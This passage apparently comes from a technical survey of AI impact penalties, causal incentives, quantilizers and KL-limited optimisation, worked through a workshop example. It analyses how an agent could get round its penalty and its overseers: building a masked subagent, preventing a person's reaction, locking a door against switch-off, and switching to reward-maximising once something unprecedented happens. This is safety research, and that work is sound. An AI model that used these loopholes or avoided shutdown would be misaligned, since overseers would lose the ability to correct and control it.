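4. At every turn, building and pausing therefore lead to the same expected reward. If the agent builds, the subagent is ready on time but both lose a turn. If the agent pauses, the subagent is ready one turn later and neither loses anything more.
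5. Building leaves the agent no more to earn than waiting would, so it incurs no penalty.

In the workshop, let N be 2, and let the agent and the finished subagent each make one clip per step. If the agent builds the subagent openly, the subagent is ready with eight steps left, and the two make 16 clips, which score 0.80 before any penalty. Each building step subtracts λ from the score, so the plan scores 0.80 − 2λ. If λ is above 0.15, making ten ordinary clips scores higher.

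The agent can instead write a program at the first step that gives the subagent a fixed starting time. Once switched on, the subagent stays idle and keeps the agent idle until six steps remain. Then both start work, which yields 0.60. The agent could still discard the program and build an open subagent from scratch.

| Steps left | Action | Left to earn after acting | Left to earn after waiting | Divisor | Penalty |
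|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | write the program | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 9 | finish and switch on | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the first row, both figures are what an open subagent would earn if the agent started building it at the next step. In the second row, an agent that waits can still make one clip and finish the subagent by its starting time. The agent gets 0.60 with no penalty at any λ, more than the 0.50 from honest work.

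Intent verification would forbid both of these steps, since the first is only as good as waiting and the second is worse. Armstrong's trick depends on preparation that equation 5 ignores and intent verification bans, so a designer could close this loophole by imposing both rules. But the agent would then be penalised λ for every preparatory step that intent verification allows, so the two-step clip would be as unattractive as before. The combination would also inherit intent verification's weakness against steps that hide something and help a little.

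Turner first argued that an agent would gain nothing from a subagent that kept the penalty at zero, because the subagent would have to limit the agent's ability to earn R. Armstrong replied that the subagent only has to cripple the agent, making all the agent's actions equally useless, and can then maximise R itself. Turner basically agreed that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can undermine AUP. One reader suggested replacing waiting with a random action as the default, so that the agent couldn't avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Turner worried that an agent able to predict the random action might arrange for it to be very useful.

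Turner observed that people had repeatedly announced problems that doomed AUP and that he had usually solved them by changing the design, whereas Armstrong observed that he had usually found a way to break the impact measures that people repeatedly said worked. Turner later thought it somewhat more likely than not that this problem has no clean solution. Armstrong's record seems more relevant here, because the self-restriction argument still applied after all four of Turner's changes.

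### Other measures with the same weakness

Armstrong's 2020 series of posts, *Subagents and impact measures*, examined which other penalties a subagent can defeat. The fullest post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, uses a grid world with two buttons. The agent earns its reward when a robot presses the blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent could get a robot onto the red button, which stands in for some dangerous ability. Parts for a second robot lie next to the agent.

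With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent builds the second robot and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever serves the goal. During those two turns the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its measured ability never changes. After that the agent waits forever without penalty, while nothing restrains the second robot.

Comparing longer predicted futures doesn't necessarily help. If the penalty is based on predictions in which the agent follows some fixed policy for several turns, the subagent can preserve the agent's abilities while the agent follows that policy and do as it likes once the agent departs from it. This workaround fails only if the predicted policy is to wait, because the subagent then can't tell the predicted future from the real one.

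The inaction-from-start baseline works better. The agent starts eight squares from the red button and is penalised for coming any closer, so on its own it has to take a long, winding corridor to the blue button. The penalty measures how soon the agent could have the red button pressed, so a subagent that the agent no longer controls can take the short corridor past it. But the subagent can't press the red button on its way. If it were about to, the agent could get the button pressed just by waiting, and the penalty would rise. The penalty was meant to stop the agent from becoming more able to press the red button, but here it only stops the subagent from pressing it.

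A penalty for losing abilities is harder to escape. If the agent gives its only set of legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs the penalty, unless the subagent will go there on the agent's orders. So the agent has to keep its abilities, directly or through the subagent, as the penalty is meant to ensure.

The table gives Armstrong's overall results on whether a subagent defeats each penalty, including his own "twenty billion questions" proposal.

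| Penalty | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | no | yes |
| Relative reachability | no | yes |
| AUP | mostly | yes |

Krakovna took this as evidence that the stepwise baseline is the main cause, and added the subagent problem to her list of faults in that baseline. Turner pointed out that relative reachability and AUP share a formal weakness, since neither detects excess power gained through a subagent. This weakness matters less for relative reachability, which was meant to keep the agent able to reach many states, not to limit its power. Equation 5 uses the stepwise baseline, which is the more vulnerable one, and penalises only gains.

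The obvious fix is to count what the subagent could do as part of what the agent could do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that this requires defining a subagent, which is hard. Instead of sending a robot past the red button, the agent could roll a boulder past it. Momentum determines the boulder's path just as a program determines the robot's, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had pursued a different goal.

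The agent may not need a second machine. In the same grid world, it could disable its own ability to turn while walking. It could then walk straight past the red button without becoming able to reach it, so it would not be penalised for gaining ability.

These are toy cases, and a penalty with many auxiliary goals would place many more constraints on the subagent's design. Armstrong replies that a capable agent would also have many more ways to satisfy them, and that it only needs to bring the penalty below what honest work would incur, not to zero. An *Appendix* to the series adds that a subagent powerful enough to control the agent's prospects has many ways to hold them at whatever level keeps the penalty low.

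## Causal definitions of intended effects and side effects

Intent verification checks only whether an action helps the agent's goal, so it treats wiping up the oil and preventing the person's reaction alike. Causal accounts identify which of an action's effects are the means by which the agent raises its score. The agent gains when the person doesn't react, but it gains nothing from the clean floor.

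### A diagram of the workshop

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with nodes for the agent's decision, the things the decision may affect, and the utility that the agent maximises. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. The arrows have to represent causes, not just correlations. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model.

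In the workshop, let D be the agent's whole plan for the ten remaining steps, C the number of clips and P the person's response. If the agent cares only about u_A, the diagram is

$$D\to C\to u_A\qquad\qquad D\to P$$

An impact penalty that counts the person's response adds an arrow:

$$D\to C\to u_A\qquad\qquad D\to P\to \text{penalty}$$

With the same penalties as in the earlier calculation, the plans compare as follows.

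| Plan | u_A | Does the person respond? | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Make ten clips | 0.50 | yes | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Wipe up the oil, make nine clips | 0.45 | yes | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Prevent the reaction, make nine clips | 0.45 | no | 0.02 | 0.43 |

### Incentives to control and incentives to affect

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines two incentives on such diagrams. The narrower one is the instrumental control incentive. Take an optimal policy π\*, change one variable W to the value it would have had after some other decision d, and leave everything else as π\* would have it, apart from what the change in W itself affects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on W if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected utility:

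$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\bigl[U_{W_d}\bigr]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\bigl[U\bigr]$$

Without the penalty, the best plan is to make ten clips, which scores 0.50 whether or not the person responds, so the agent has no incentive to control the response. With the penalty, the best plan is to prevent the response, which scores 0.43. The same plan would score 0.23 if the person responded anyway, so the penalty has created an incentive to control the response. Carey notes that this happens whenever a designer penalises impact on a variable that the agent can affect, because the agent then tries to keep that variable close to its baseline.

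An incentive to control a variable W requires a path of arrows in the graph from the decision to W and on to a utility node. As *Agent Incentives* (2021) puts it, the variable has to be both possible to control and useful. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) observes that under an older definition, which didn't require the decision to affect the variable, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about. Even when the path exists, the incentive may be absent, depending on the numerical values in the model.

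The impact incentive also covers side effects. The designer picks a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(W_\pi,W_{\pi'})\bigr]>c$$

Here the graph only needs a path of arrows from the decision to W and a path, possibly a separate one, from the decision to a utility node. P meets this condition in the diagram without a penalty. Every optimal plan makes ten clips, which provokes a response that would not occur if the agent never acted, although the agent gains nothing from that response.

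The vase example is less clear. If breaking the vase saves a step, every optimal plan breaks it, so there is an impact incentive. But in the original workshop case, the careful method was just as fast, so one optimal plan leaves the vase whole. Under the definition, there is then no impact incentive on the vase, even though the agent may still break it.

Carey presents the impact incentive as the more inclusive of the two, which is true of the graphs. With a particular baseline, however, it can exclude cases that the narrower incentive includes. If the baseline is never acting, preventing the reaction has no impact on the person's response, because nobody responds in either case.

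### What an agent intends

An agent can have an incentive to control something without intending to bring it about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by the reason an agent chose one policy over another. Suppose the agent follows π, which scores higher than an alternative π̂. Now fix W at the value it has under π, whatever the agent does. If that makes the alternative at least as good, W was the reason for the choice:

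$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\bigl[U_{W_\pi}\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[U\bigr]$$

W can be one variable or several, but it must contain nothing superfluous, or every side effect would count as intended.

Preventing the reaction scores 0.43, but if the person were certain not to respond, making ten clips would score 0.50. So the agent prevents the reaction in order to affect the person. Without the penalty, never acting would be just as good as a plan that breaks the vase while making clips if ten clips were certain to appear anyway, but not if only the broken vase were certain. So the agent intends to make the clips but not to break the vase.

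*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. He knows the car will burn, but he would start the fire even if something else were going to destroy the car, so its destruction is an unintended side effect. The paper's definition of intent matches what lawyers call direct intent and leaves out the broader legal notion that also covers nearly certain side effects.

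Ward and colleagues' main change is to define intention for particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition for outcomes requires that the agent intend to influence the variable and that the outcome be the best one possible under its policy. Ward and colleagues compare the two definitions on a system that recommends videos and earns reward when the user watches. The reward is highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, which the system can't cause. Under the older definition, the system intends only the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, whereas under the new one it intends the viewing that it causes.

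They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision must be an actual cause of that outcome, at least in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, this means the outcome would not have occurred if the agent had decided differently. They also prove that intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical condition, a path from the decision through the variable to utility.

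Despite the shared condition, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a response it doesn't intend to cause. Suppose the agent can't prevent the person's reaction, so its best plan is to make ten clips, for a score of 0.30. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the response, because the plan would score 0.50 if the person did nothing. But it doesn't intend to provoke the person, because guaranteeing the response would only lower the score for never acting, from 0 to −0.20. A rule against instrumental control incentives would prohibit this honest work, while a rule against intending to affect the person would allow it.

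Such a rule also does better than intent verification when a step helps only a little. Suppose preventing the reaction also speeds up the machine, adding 0.001 to u_A. The step now beats waiting, so it passes the granular form. But if the person were certain not to respond, an agent that waited for one step and then made nine clips would score 0.45, more than the plan's 0.431, so the response is still the reason for the choice. If neither effect were reason enough by itself, Ward and colleagues would count both as intended, as when someone gives to charity partly to help people and partly for the tax deduction.

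They also give a test that needs no access to the agent's goal or beliefs. The tester guarantees the outcome in advance and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the far end of the level kept running to the end even when the coin lay directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped for the coin. The owner of the workshop could likewise arrange for the person to be away and see whether the agent still takes precautions against a response.

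This test matches the original definition only if the agent would choose optimally after every such change and never switches policy without a gain. It can mislead when applied to a real system. For example, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but it is more likely that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

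### Removing an incentive

Judging intentions is one option. Another is to change the objective so that the agent has nothing to gain through a chosen variable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for what they call delicate state, meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, such as people's political beliefs. The designer predicts what the delicate variable Z would do after a default action ā, and scores every action a as if Z did that:

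$$U_{\text{path-specific}}(a)=U\bigl(a,\ Z_{\bar a}\bigr)$$

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. If the designer scores plans as though the person never moves, the short path is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. The agent still sees where the person actually is, so when the researchers made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path because nobody was in the way.

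In the workshop example, we can treat the person's response as the delicate variable. If the default is never acting, nobody responds in the scored version of events, so making ten clips scores 0.50 and preventing the response scores 0.43. If the default is making ten clips, the person always responds in that version, and the scores are 0.30 and 0.23. With either default, the agent makes its clips and leaves the person alone. It also has no reason to provoke someone else into breaking the vase, because the objective excludes both benefits and penalties that come through the person's response.

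A path-specific objective could therefore replace intent verification alongside an impact penalty. The penalty would protect the vase by giving the agent an incentive to control it, and the path-specific objective would remove the agent's incentive to control the person.

The agent may still harm the variable by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require a third property, stability, which means that behaviour not aimed at the variable is unlikely to damage it. They simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Removing the incentive to shift users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. A vase isn't stable either, since an agent can knock it over by accident.

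Much also depends on which variable the designer chooses. In the coffee example, someone will switch off the agent if they see it going over the baby, and intent verification let the agent lock the door first. The analysis here treats each route as a single decision and waiting as the default.

| Route | Real score | Switch-off held at "no" | Door held at "unlocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the baby | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
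| Lock the door, then straight | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the delicate variable is whether the person uses the switch, the agent no longer locks the door and goes straight over the baby, because it ignores the prospect of being stopped. If the delicate variable is the door, the agent gains nothing by locking it and takes the detour. The person's response deters the agent from bad behaviour but also gives it a reason to hide, so the designer has to remove that reason while keeping the deterrent.

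### Harm compared with a default

None of this gives the agent a reason to spare a vase that its goal leaves out. Richens and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much worse off someone is than they would have been after a default action. In a simple form, with V for how well the person fares, the harm done by an action a is

$$\text{harm}(a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(V_{\bar a}-V_a,\ 0\bigr)\bigr]$$

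and the designer subtracts some multiple of it from the agent's score. The comparison is made case by case, so luck in one case can't cancel damage in another. An act that leaves a person better off by 0.10 half the time and worse off by 0.10 the other half has no average effect, but its expected harm is 0.05.

Richens and colleagues distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. Suppose a soldier dies, but would also have died if an officer had chosen differently, because other people would then have acted differently too. A definition based on actual causation may hold one of those people's behaviour fixed, which implies that the soldier would have survived and that the officer is to blame. Richens and colleagues let everyone's behaviour change with the officer's choice, so the officer's harm is zero. In another example, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob.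 A rule that compares her choice with every alternative open to her would imply that she harmed him. If the default is to keep the clubs, she only failed to benefit him.

Suppose the workshop's owner values a whole vase at 0.10 and a clean floor at 0.10, the default is never acting, and harm counts at full weight. The agent is then penalized 0.10 for breaking the vase, whether or not it meant to. It receives no penalty for leaving oil that it found, but the penalty for leaving oil that it spilled is 0.10. That is more than the value of the clip it gives up by wiping, so it wipes up its own spills. Few of the earlier penalties gave it a strong enough reason to do that.

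The case where the agent prevents the person's reaction is harder to handle. If V depends only on the state of the workshop, the measured harm is zero, because the shelves stay up whether the agent never acts or stops the person from taking them down. V has to include the person's freedom to respond. The agent can also offset harm with good, as under the losses-only reward of Alamdari and colleagues. If breaking the vase saves two steps and wiping up oil that was already there takes one, the agent can do both and gain a clip.

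### What the designer has to supply

The second row of the table is a rule that forbids any plan meant to affect the person's response.

| Account | Break the vase | Wipe up oil it found | Prevent the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent verification, granular form | allows | forbids | forbids |
| No intention to affect the person | allows | allows | forbids |
| Path-specific objective, response held fixed | no deterrent | allows, no gain | allows, no gain |
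| Penalty on harm | penalises | allows, no gain | penalises if V includes freedom to respond |

The causal accounts distinguish the oil from the person's reaction. They also allow the agent to put down a mat before an oily job, because the designer has listed the person's reaction, but not the floor, as protected. However, a path-specific objective blocks only the causal paths that the designer names, whereas intent verification forbade the mask on the second machine even though nobody had thought of masks.

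The designer also needs a causal model, and two reasonable models of one system can classify the same effect differently. Carey describes a learning agent that estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the highest. If the designer models the whole agent as maximising reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If the designer models only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, there is no such incentive and the next state is a side effect, even though the machine behaves the same way. The robot and vase example has the same problem. Breaking the vase is a means to the robot's goal if the diagram has an arrow from the broken vase to a shorter journey, but a side effect if separate arrows run from the route to the breakage and to the journey time.

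Even with the right diagram, the designer may not be able to calculate the score. A path-specific objective depends on how the person would have responded after a different action in otherwise identical circumstances. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't reveal this beyond a single time step. Outside a simulator, the designer has to rely on assumptions about how the person would have behaved.

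## Limiting how strongly the agent optimises

Under every rule so far, the agent still searches as hard as it can for the highest-scoring plan. If the rule has a gap, such as a masked subagent or an unprotected door, a strong enough search will find it. Some proposals weaken the search instead. Most of them need a description of how people ordinarily behave in the workshop, but none of them measures what changes there.

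### Choosing at random from the better plans

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each plan a probability, such as the probability that a person would follow it. The agent ranks the plans by u_A, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks a plan from that fraction at random, in proportion to γ. If q is 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to plans that people might follow.

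According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most ten times that of the base distribution. The proof is short. Keeping only the top fraction q raises the probability of any plan by a factor of at most 1/q, so the quantilizer follows plan a with probability Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm done by plan a, and is never negative, then

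$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

Suppose a person running the workshop has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in a hundred thousand, and with q at 0.01 it is at most one in ten thousand. The designer doesn't have to know what the disaster would be. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee on harm scores higher on u_A.

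*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows that random choice also helps when the reward signal is sometimes wrong. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.8, but five of them are really worth nothing. An agent that picks among the 100 at random gets at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 on average. A maximiser picks the state that shows the highest reward, which may well be one of the five.

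### The second machine under a quantilizer

The coarse form of intent verification allows the agent only to wait or take the best action for u_A, whereas a quantilizer usually avoids that action if people rarely take it.

Suppose 1,000 people have run the workshop for ten steps with a second machine for sale. The masked subagent in the table is the one described earlier.

| Plan | u_A | People who follow it | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
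|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the second machine, then make clips | 0.90 | 10 | 10% |
| Build a masked subagent | 0.75 | 1 | 1% |
| Make ten clips carefully | 0.50 | 780 | 88% |
| Make ten clips and break the vase | 0.50 | 9 | 1% |
| Wipe up the oil, make nine clips | 0.45 | 190 | 0 |
| Prevent the person's reaction, make nine clips | 0.45 | 10 | 0 |

The top tenth is 100 people's plans, made up of the first eleven and 89 of the 789 that tie at 0.50. Under the definition in Turner's dissertation, tied plans share the remaining probability in proportion to γ.

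The agent makes ten clips on the old machine 89% of the time, which the coarse form would not have allowed. Turner's near-greedy relaxation could have allowed this plan, but the agent would still have searched the permitted actions for the one with the best penalised score.

The quantilizer still buys the machine one time in ten. If the designer lowers q to 0.02, it buys the machine half the time, and at 0.01 it always does. Average u_A rises from 0.54 to 0.71 and then 0.90, so a designer who watches only the output has a reason to keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting this setting can seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

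### What the bound assumes

The bound is only useful if actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm. It also doesn't ensure that the quantilizer does the good things people do. In the example, 190 people wipe up the oil, but the quantilizer never does. If the designer counts leaving the oil as harm, the bound doesn't limit it, because the probability of that harm under the base distribution is already 81%, and ten times that is more than 100%.

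A trustworthy base distribution may be hard to find. If γ gives every possible action the same probability, a grab for control is as likely as any other action. Turner's dissertation includes quantilizers of this kind among the decision rules covered by his results on power-seeking. Human behaviour is a better source. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model, which produces plans like those in its training data, conditional on the plan scoring well. A cruder method is to draw ten plans from the model and carry out the best. A given plan turns up in ten draws with at most ten times its base probability, so the factor of ten still applies. But this bound is relative to the model, which may not match human behaviour.

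The bound also gets much weaker if the agent quantilizes again at every step. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and a person would take each one time in ten, so the person's chance of completing the sequence is one in ten billion. If each action is the best available for u_A, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes all ten with certainty. If it instead picks a whole ten-step plan at the start, its chance is at most one in a billion. The problem is smaller when the harm at each step depends on that step alone, because the risks then add up. Ten steps with a risk of one in a hundred thousand each have a total risk of at most one in ten thousand.

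An agent can get around many limits on optimisation by building a subagent. If it only aims for a good enough result, it might build a maximiser, since a maximiser will probably achieve one. According to MIRI, a quantilizer avoids this if delegating to a maximiser is sufficiently unusual under γ. In the table, the quantilizer builds the masked subagent 1% of the time, which is the most the bound allows. However, *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build agents that are also quantilizers. The bound limits how often the agent builds a subagent, but not what the subagent does afterwards.

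### Staying close to a base policy

Developers of language models commonly use a related limit. They train a base policy π₀ to predict text, and then train a policy π to earn a reward R while penalising it for moving away from π₀:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly the agent's actions would indicate, on average, that they came from π and not from π₀. Its unit here is the nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective:

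$$\pi^*(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Any plan that is possible under π₀ therefore remains possible, and its probability is multiplied by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. With the 1,000 people as the base policy, u_A as the reward and β = 0.1, the odds of buying the second machine, compared with making ten clips, rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The agent buys the machine 37% of the time, makes ten clips carefully 53% of the time and wipes up the oil 8% of the time. It builds the masked subagent 0.8% of the time, breaks the vase 0.6% of the time and prevents the reaction 0.4% of the time.

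A designer can also set a fixed limit on how far the agent's policy may diverge from the base policy. Following one plan with certainty takes ln(1/p) nats of divergence, where p is the plan's probability under the base policy. The base policy builds the masked subagent with probability one in a thousand, so always building it takes 6.9 nats. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent can follow with certainty any plan whose base probability is at least one in 22,026.

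The limit is weaker still when the base policy only predicts what trusted people would do, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training gives the predictor a reason to assign probability to everything people do, but not to rule out everything they would never do. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has a divergence of zero from the predictor. If it might take even one action that people never take, its divergence from the people is infinite.
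2. In a situation that has never come up before, a careful predictor can't be sure what people would do. It has to leave some probability on actions they would in fact never take.
3. The predictor favours simple hypotheses, and "from now on, do whatever earns the most reward" is simple to state.
4. So the agent can wait for something unprecedented, then switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy, and the switch uses up only a little divergence.

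They prove this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives less weight to those with longer programs. For every program that predicts people correctly, there is another that makes the same predictions until an event E and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the reward U. The second program is longer by

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d$$

where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, vξ is a number the program needs in its search for a good policy, and d is a small constant. Until E happens, no evidence can favour one program over the other. The predictor therefore keeps a share of roughly 2^(−Δ) on the switch, and the agent can make it for about Δ bits, however long it runs afterwards. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, and they become scarcer extremely slowly.

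Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the base language model Mixtral played a student and a trained agent played the teacher. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, and its total divergence from the base model was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which silence was also more likely under the base model. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent only some of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, so a designer should watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

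GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. The experiment is good evidence that a small budget is enough for an agent to switch lastingly to simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't confirm that reward-maximising policies are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues also say the model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly.

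The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic predictor. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models of the workshop's owner put the probability of making a clip at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the probability of preventing the reaction at 0.05, 0.01 and 0. The predictor uses 0.80 and 0, so the agent can never prevent the reaction, because any finite budget forbids an action with a base probability of zero. The predictor's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, this limit is at least as strict as one based on the people themselves. But nobody yet has a practical way to compute such a predictor, and the agent can't do anything that people might never do, even if it would be an improvement.

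### Aiming for a target

An agent can also aim for a certain amount of something instead of as much as possible. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent whose goal is a range of acceptable totals. Their example is to buy a total of ten oranges or apples, for at most one euro each. At each step, the agent works out which expected totals it can still reach, chooses an action, and sets a new range it can still meet. They prove that the expected total ends up in the original range, provided the world is finite, the agent knows the probabilities in it, and no state recurs.

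Suppose the workshop's owner asks for exactly nine clips, or 0.45. The agent has ten steps, so it has one to spare and must make a clip at each of the other nine. It doesn't need a second machine. It can use the spare step to wipe up the oil, or equally well to prevent the person's reaction, and still make nine clips.

Dima and colleagues would use this freedom to apply other criteria, such as avoiding side effects or staying close to a default policy. Another criterion is avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, which might well count against buying the machine. They advise against fully optimising any of these criteria, because that would bring back the problems of maximisation. Their agent would choose actions at random, with a higher chance of choosing those that score better. But if a criterion counts the person's response as a side effect of making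 clips, the agent becomes more likely to use its spare step to prevent that response than to wipe up the oil.

The guarantee covers only the average. An agent that buys the machine and runs it at full speed half the time, and does nothing the other half, also averages 0.45. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest preferring plans whose results vary less.

The target also has to be achievable by ordinary means. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), which models how people and animals settle for good enough, notes that animals short of food tend to prefer the more variable source. An artificial agent short of its target might take drastic measures simply because ordinary ones can't reach it. If the owner asks for 0.60, which the old machine can't deliver, the agent has to buy the second machine or build a subagent.

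### Low impact and mild optimisation

Mild optimisation means settling for a good enough outcome. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* discusses the worry that a low-impact agent might search through bizarre plans to remove the last trace of its impact. Turner suspected that AUP would discourage this, because further deliberation uses energy, which itself has an impact. The agent might then adopt a milder way of choosing plans, but he didn't know how to reason about this. He had at first thought that low impact and mild optimisation were "secretly the same problem". By the time he published, he no longer thought so, though he still found it plausible that a single idea underlies both.

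The workshop gives some reason to keep them apart. In the table, "rare" means that people seldom do it.

| Method | Break the vase | Wipe up the oil | Prevent the reaction | Build a masked subagent | Buy the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | unlikely if rare | never | never | unlikely if rare | unlikely if rare |
| Penalty on distance from people's policy, β = 0.1 | unlikely if rare | less often than people | less often than people | unlikely if rare | likely |
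| Budget with pessimistic predictor | forbids if any plausible model rules it out | same | same | same | same |
| Target of nine clips | permits | permits | permits | permits, no need | permits, no need |

None of these methods gives the agent a reason to protect the vase more than people would. AUP does, but it also led the agent to prevent the person's reaction. The quantilizer did not prevent the reaction because it ranked plans by u_A, without an impact penalty. If it ranked them by the penalised score instead, with the same penalties as before, preventing the reaction would outrank making ten clips. The agent would then prevent the reaction 10% of the time, ten times as often as people do.

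One suggestion for combining the two approaches is to build the penalty into the base distribution by giving lower-impact plans a higher probability. That would make the agent less likely to break the vase. But it would also make the plan of preventing the reaction more probable, because preventing the reaction lowers the measured impact.

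## Checking actions against what the user asked for and allowed

A quantilizer's standard of acceptable conduct comes from what people in general do. An agent could instead find out what its user wants and use that to judge which side effects are acceptable. Intent verification does not use this information, because it compares actions only by how much they help the agent's own goal.

### Asking which changes are acceptable

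Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe an agent that knows it may change some features of its surroundings and must never change certain others. It treats every feature it is unsure about as locked until the user says otherwise, and then looks for the best plan that remains:

$$\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}\quad\text{such that }\pi\text{ never reaches a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed}$$

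In their example, the user wants a robot to turn off a switch quickly. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve moving a box or opening a door, and the robot doesn't know whether the user would mind. Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot works out its best plan for each possible set of answers and ignores any feature that none of those plans would change. As a result, it doesn't need to ask about one of the boxes and one of the doors.

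If the robot may ask about only k features, it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret:

$$\text{MR}(q)=\max_{q',\,c}\bigl[u(q',c)-u(q,c)\bigr]$$

Here c is the set of features that the user actually doesn't mind the robot changing, and u(q,c) is the value of the robot's best safe plan after it has asked q and heard the answer. Suppose the robot would gain 0.20 by crossing the carpet and 0.10 by moving the box, and it may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the box, it could miss a gain of 0.20, which happens if only the carpet was free to change. If it asks about the carpet, it can miss at most 0.10, so it asks about the carpet.

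Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the one an exhaustive search found, and took less time. A simpler method that picked features greedily did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but the gap widened as that number grew. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same three researchers, deals with an agent that starts without a safe plan. The agent tries to find one, or to prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

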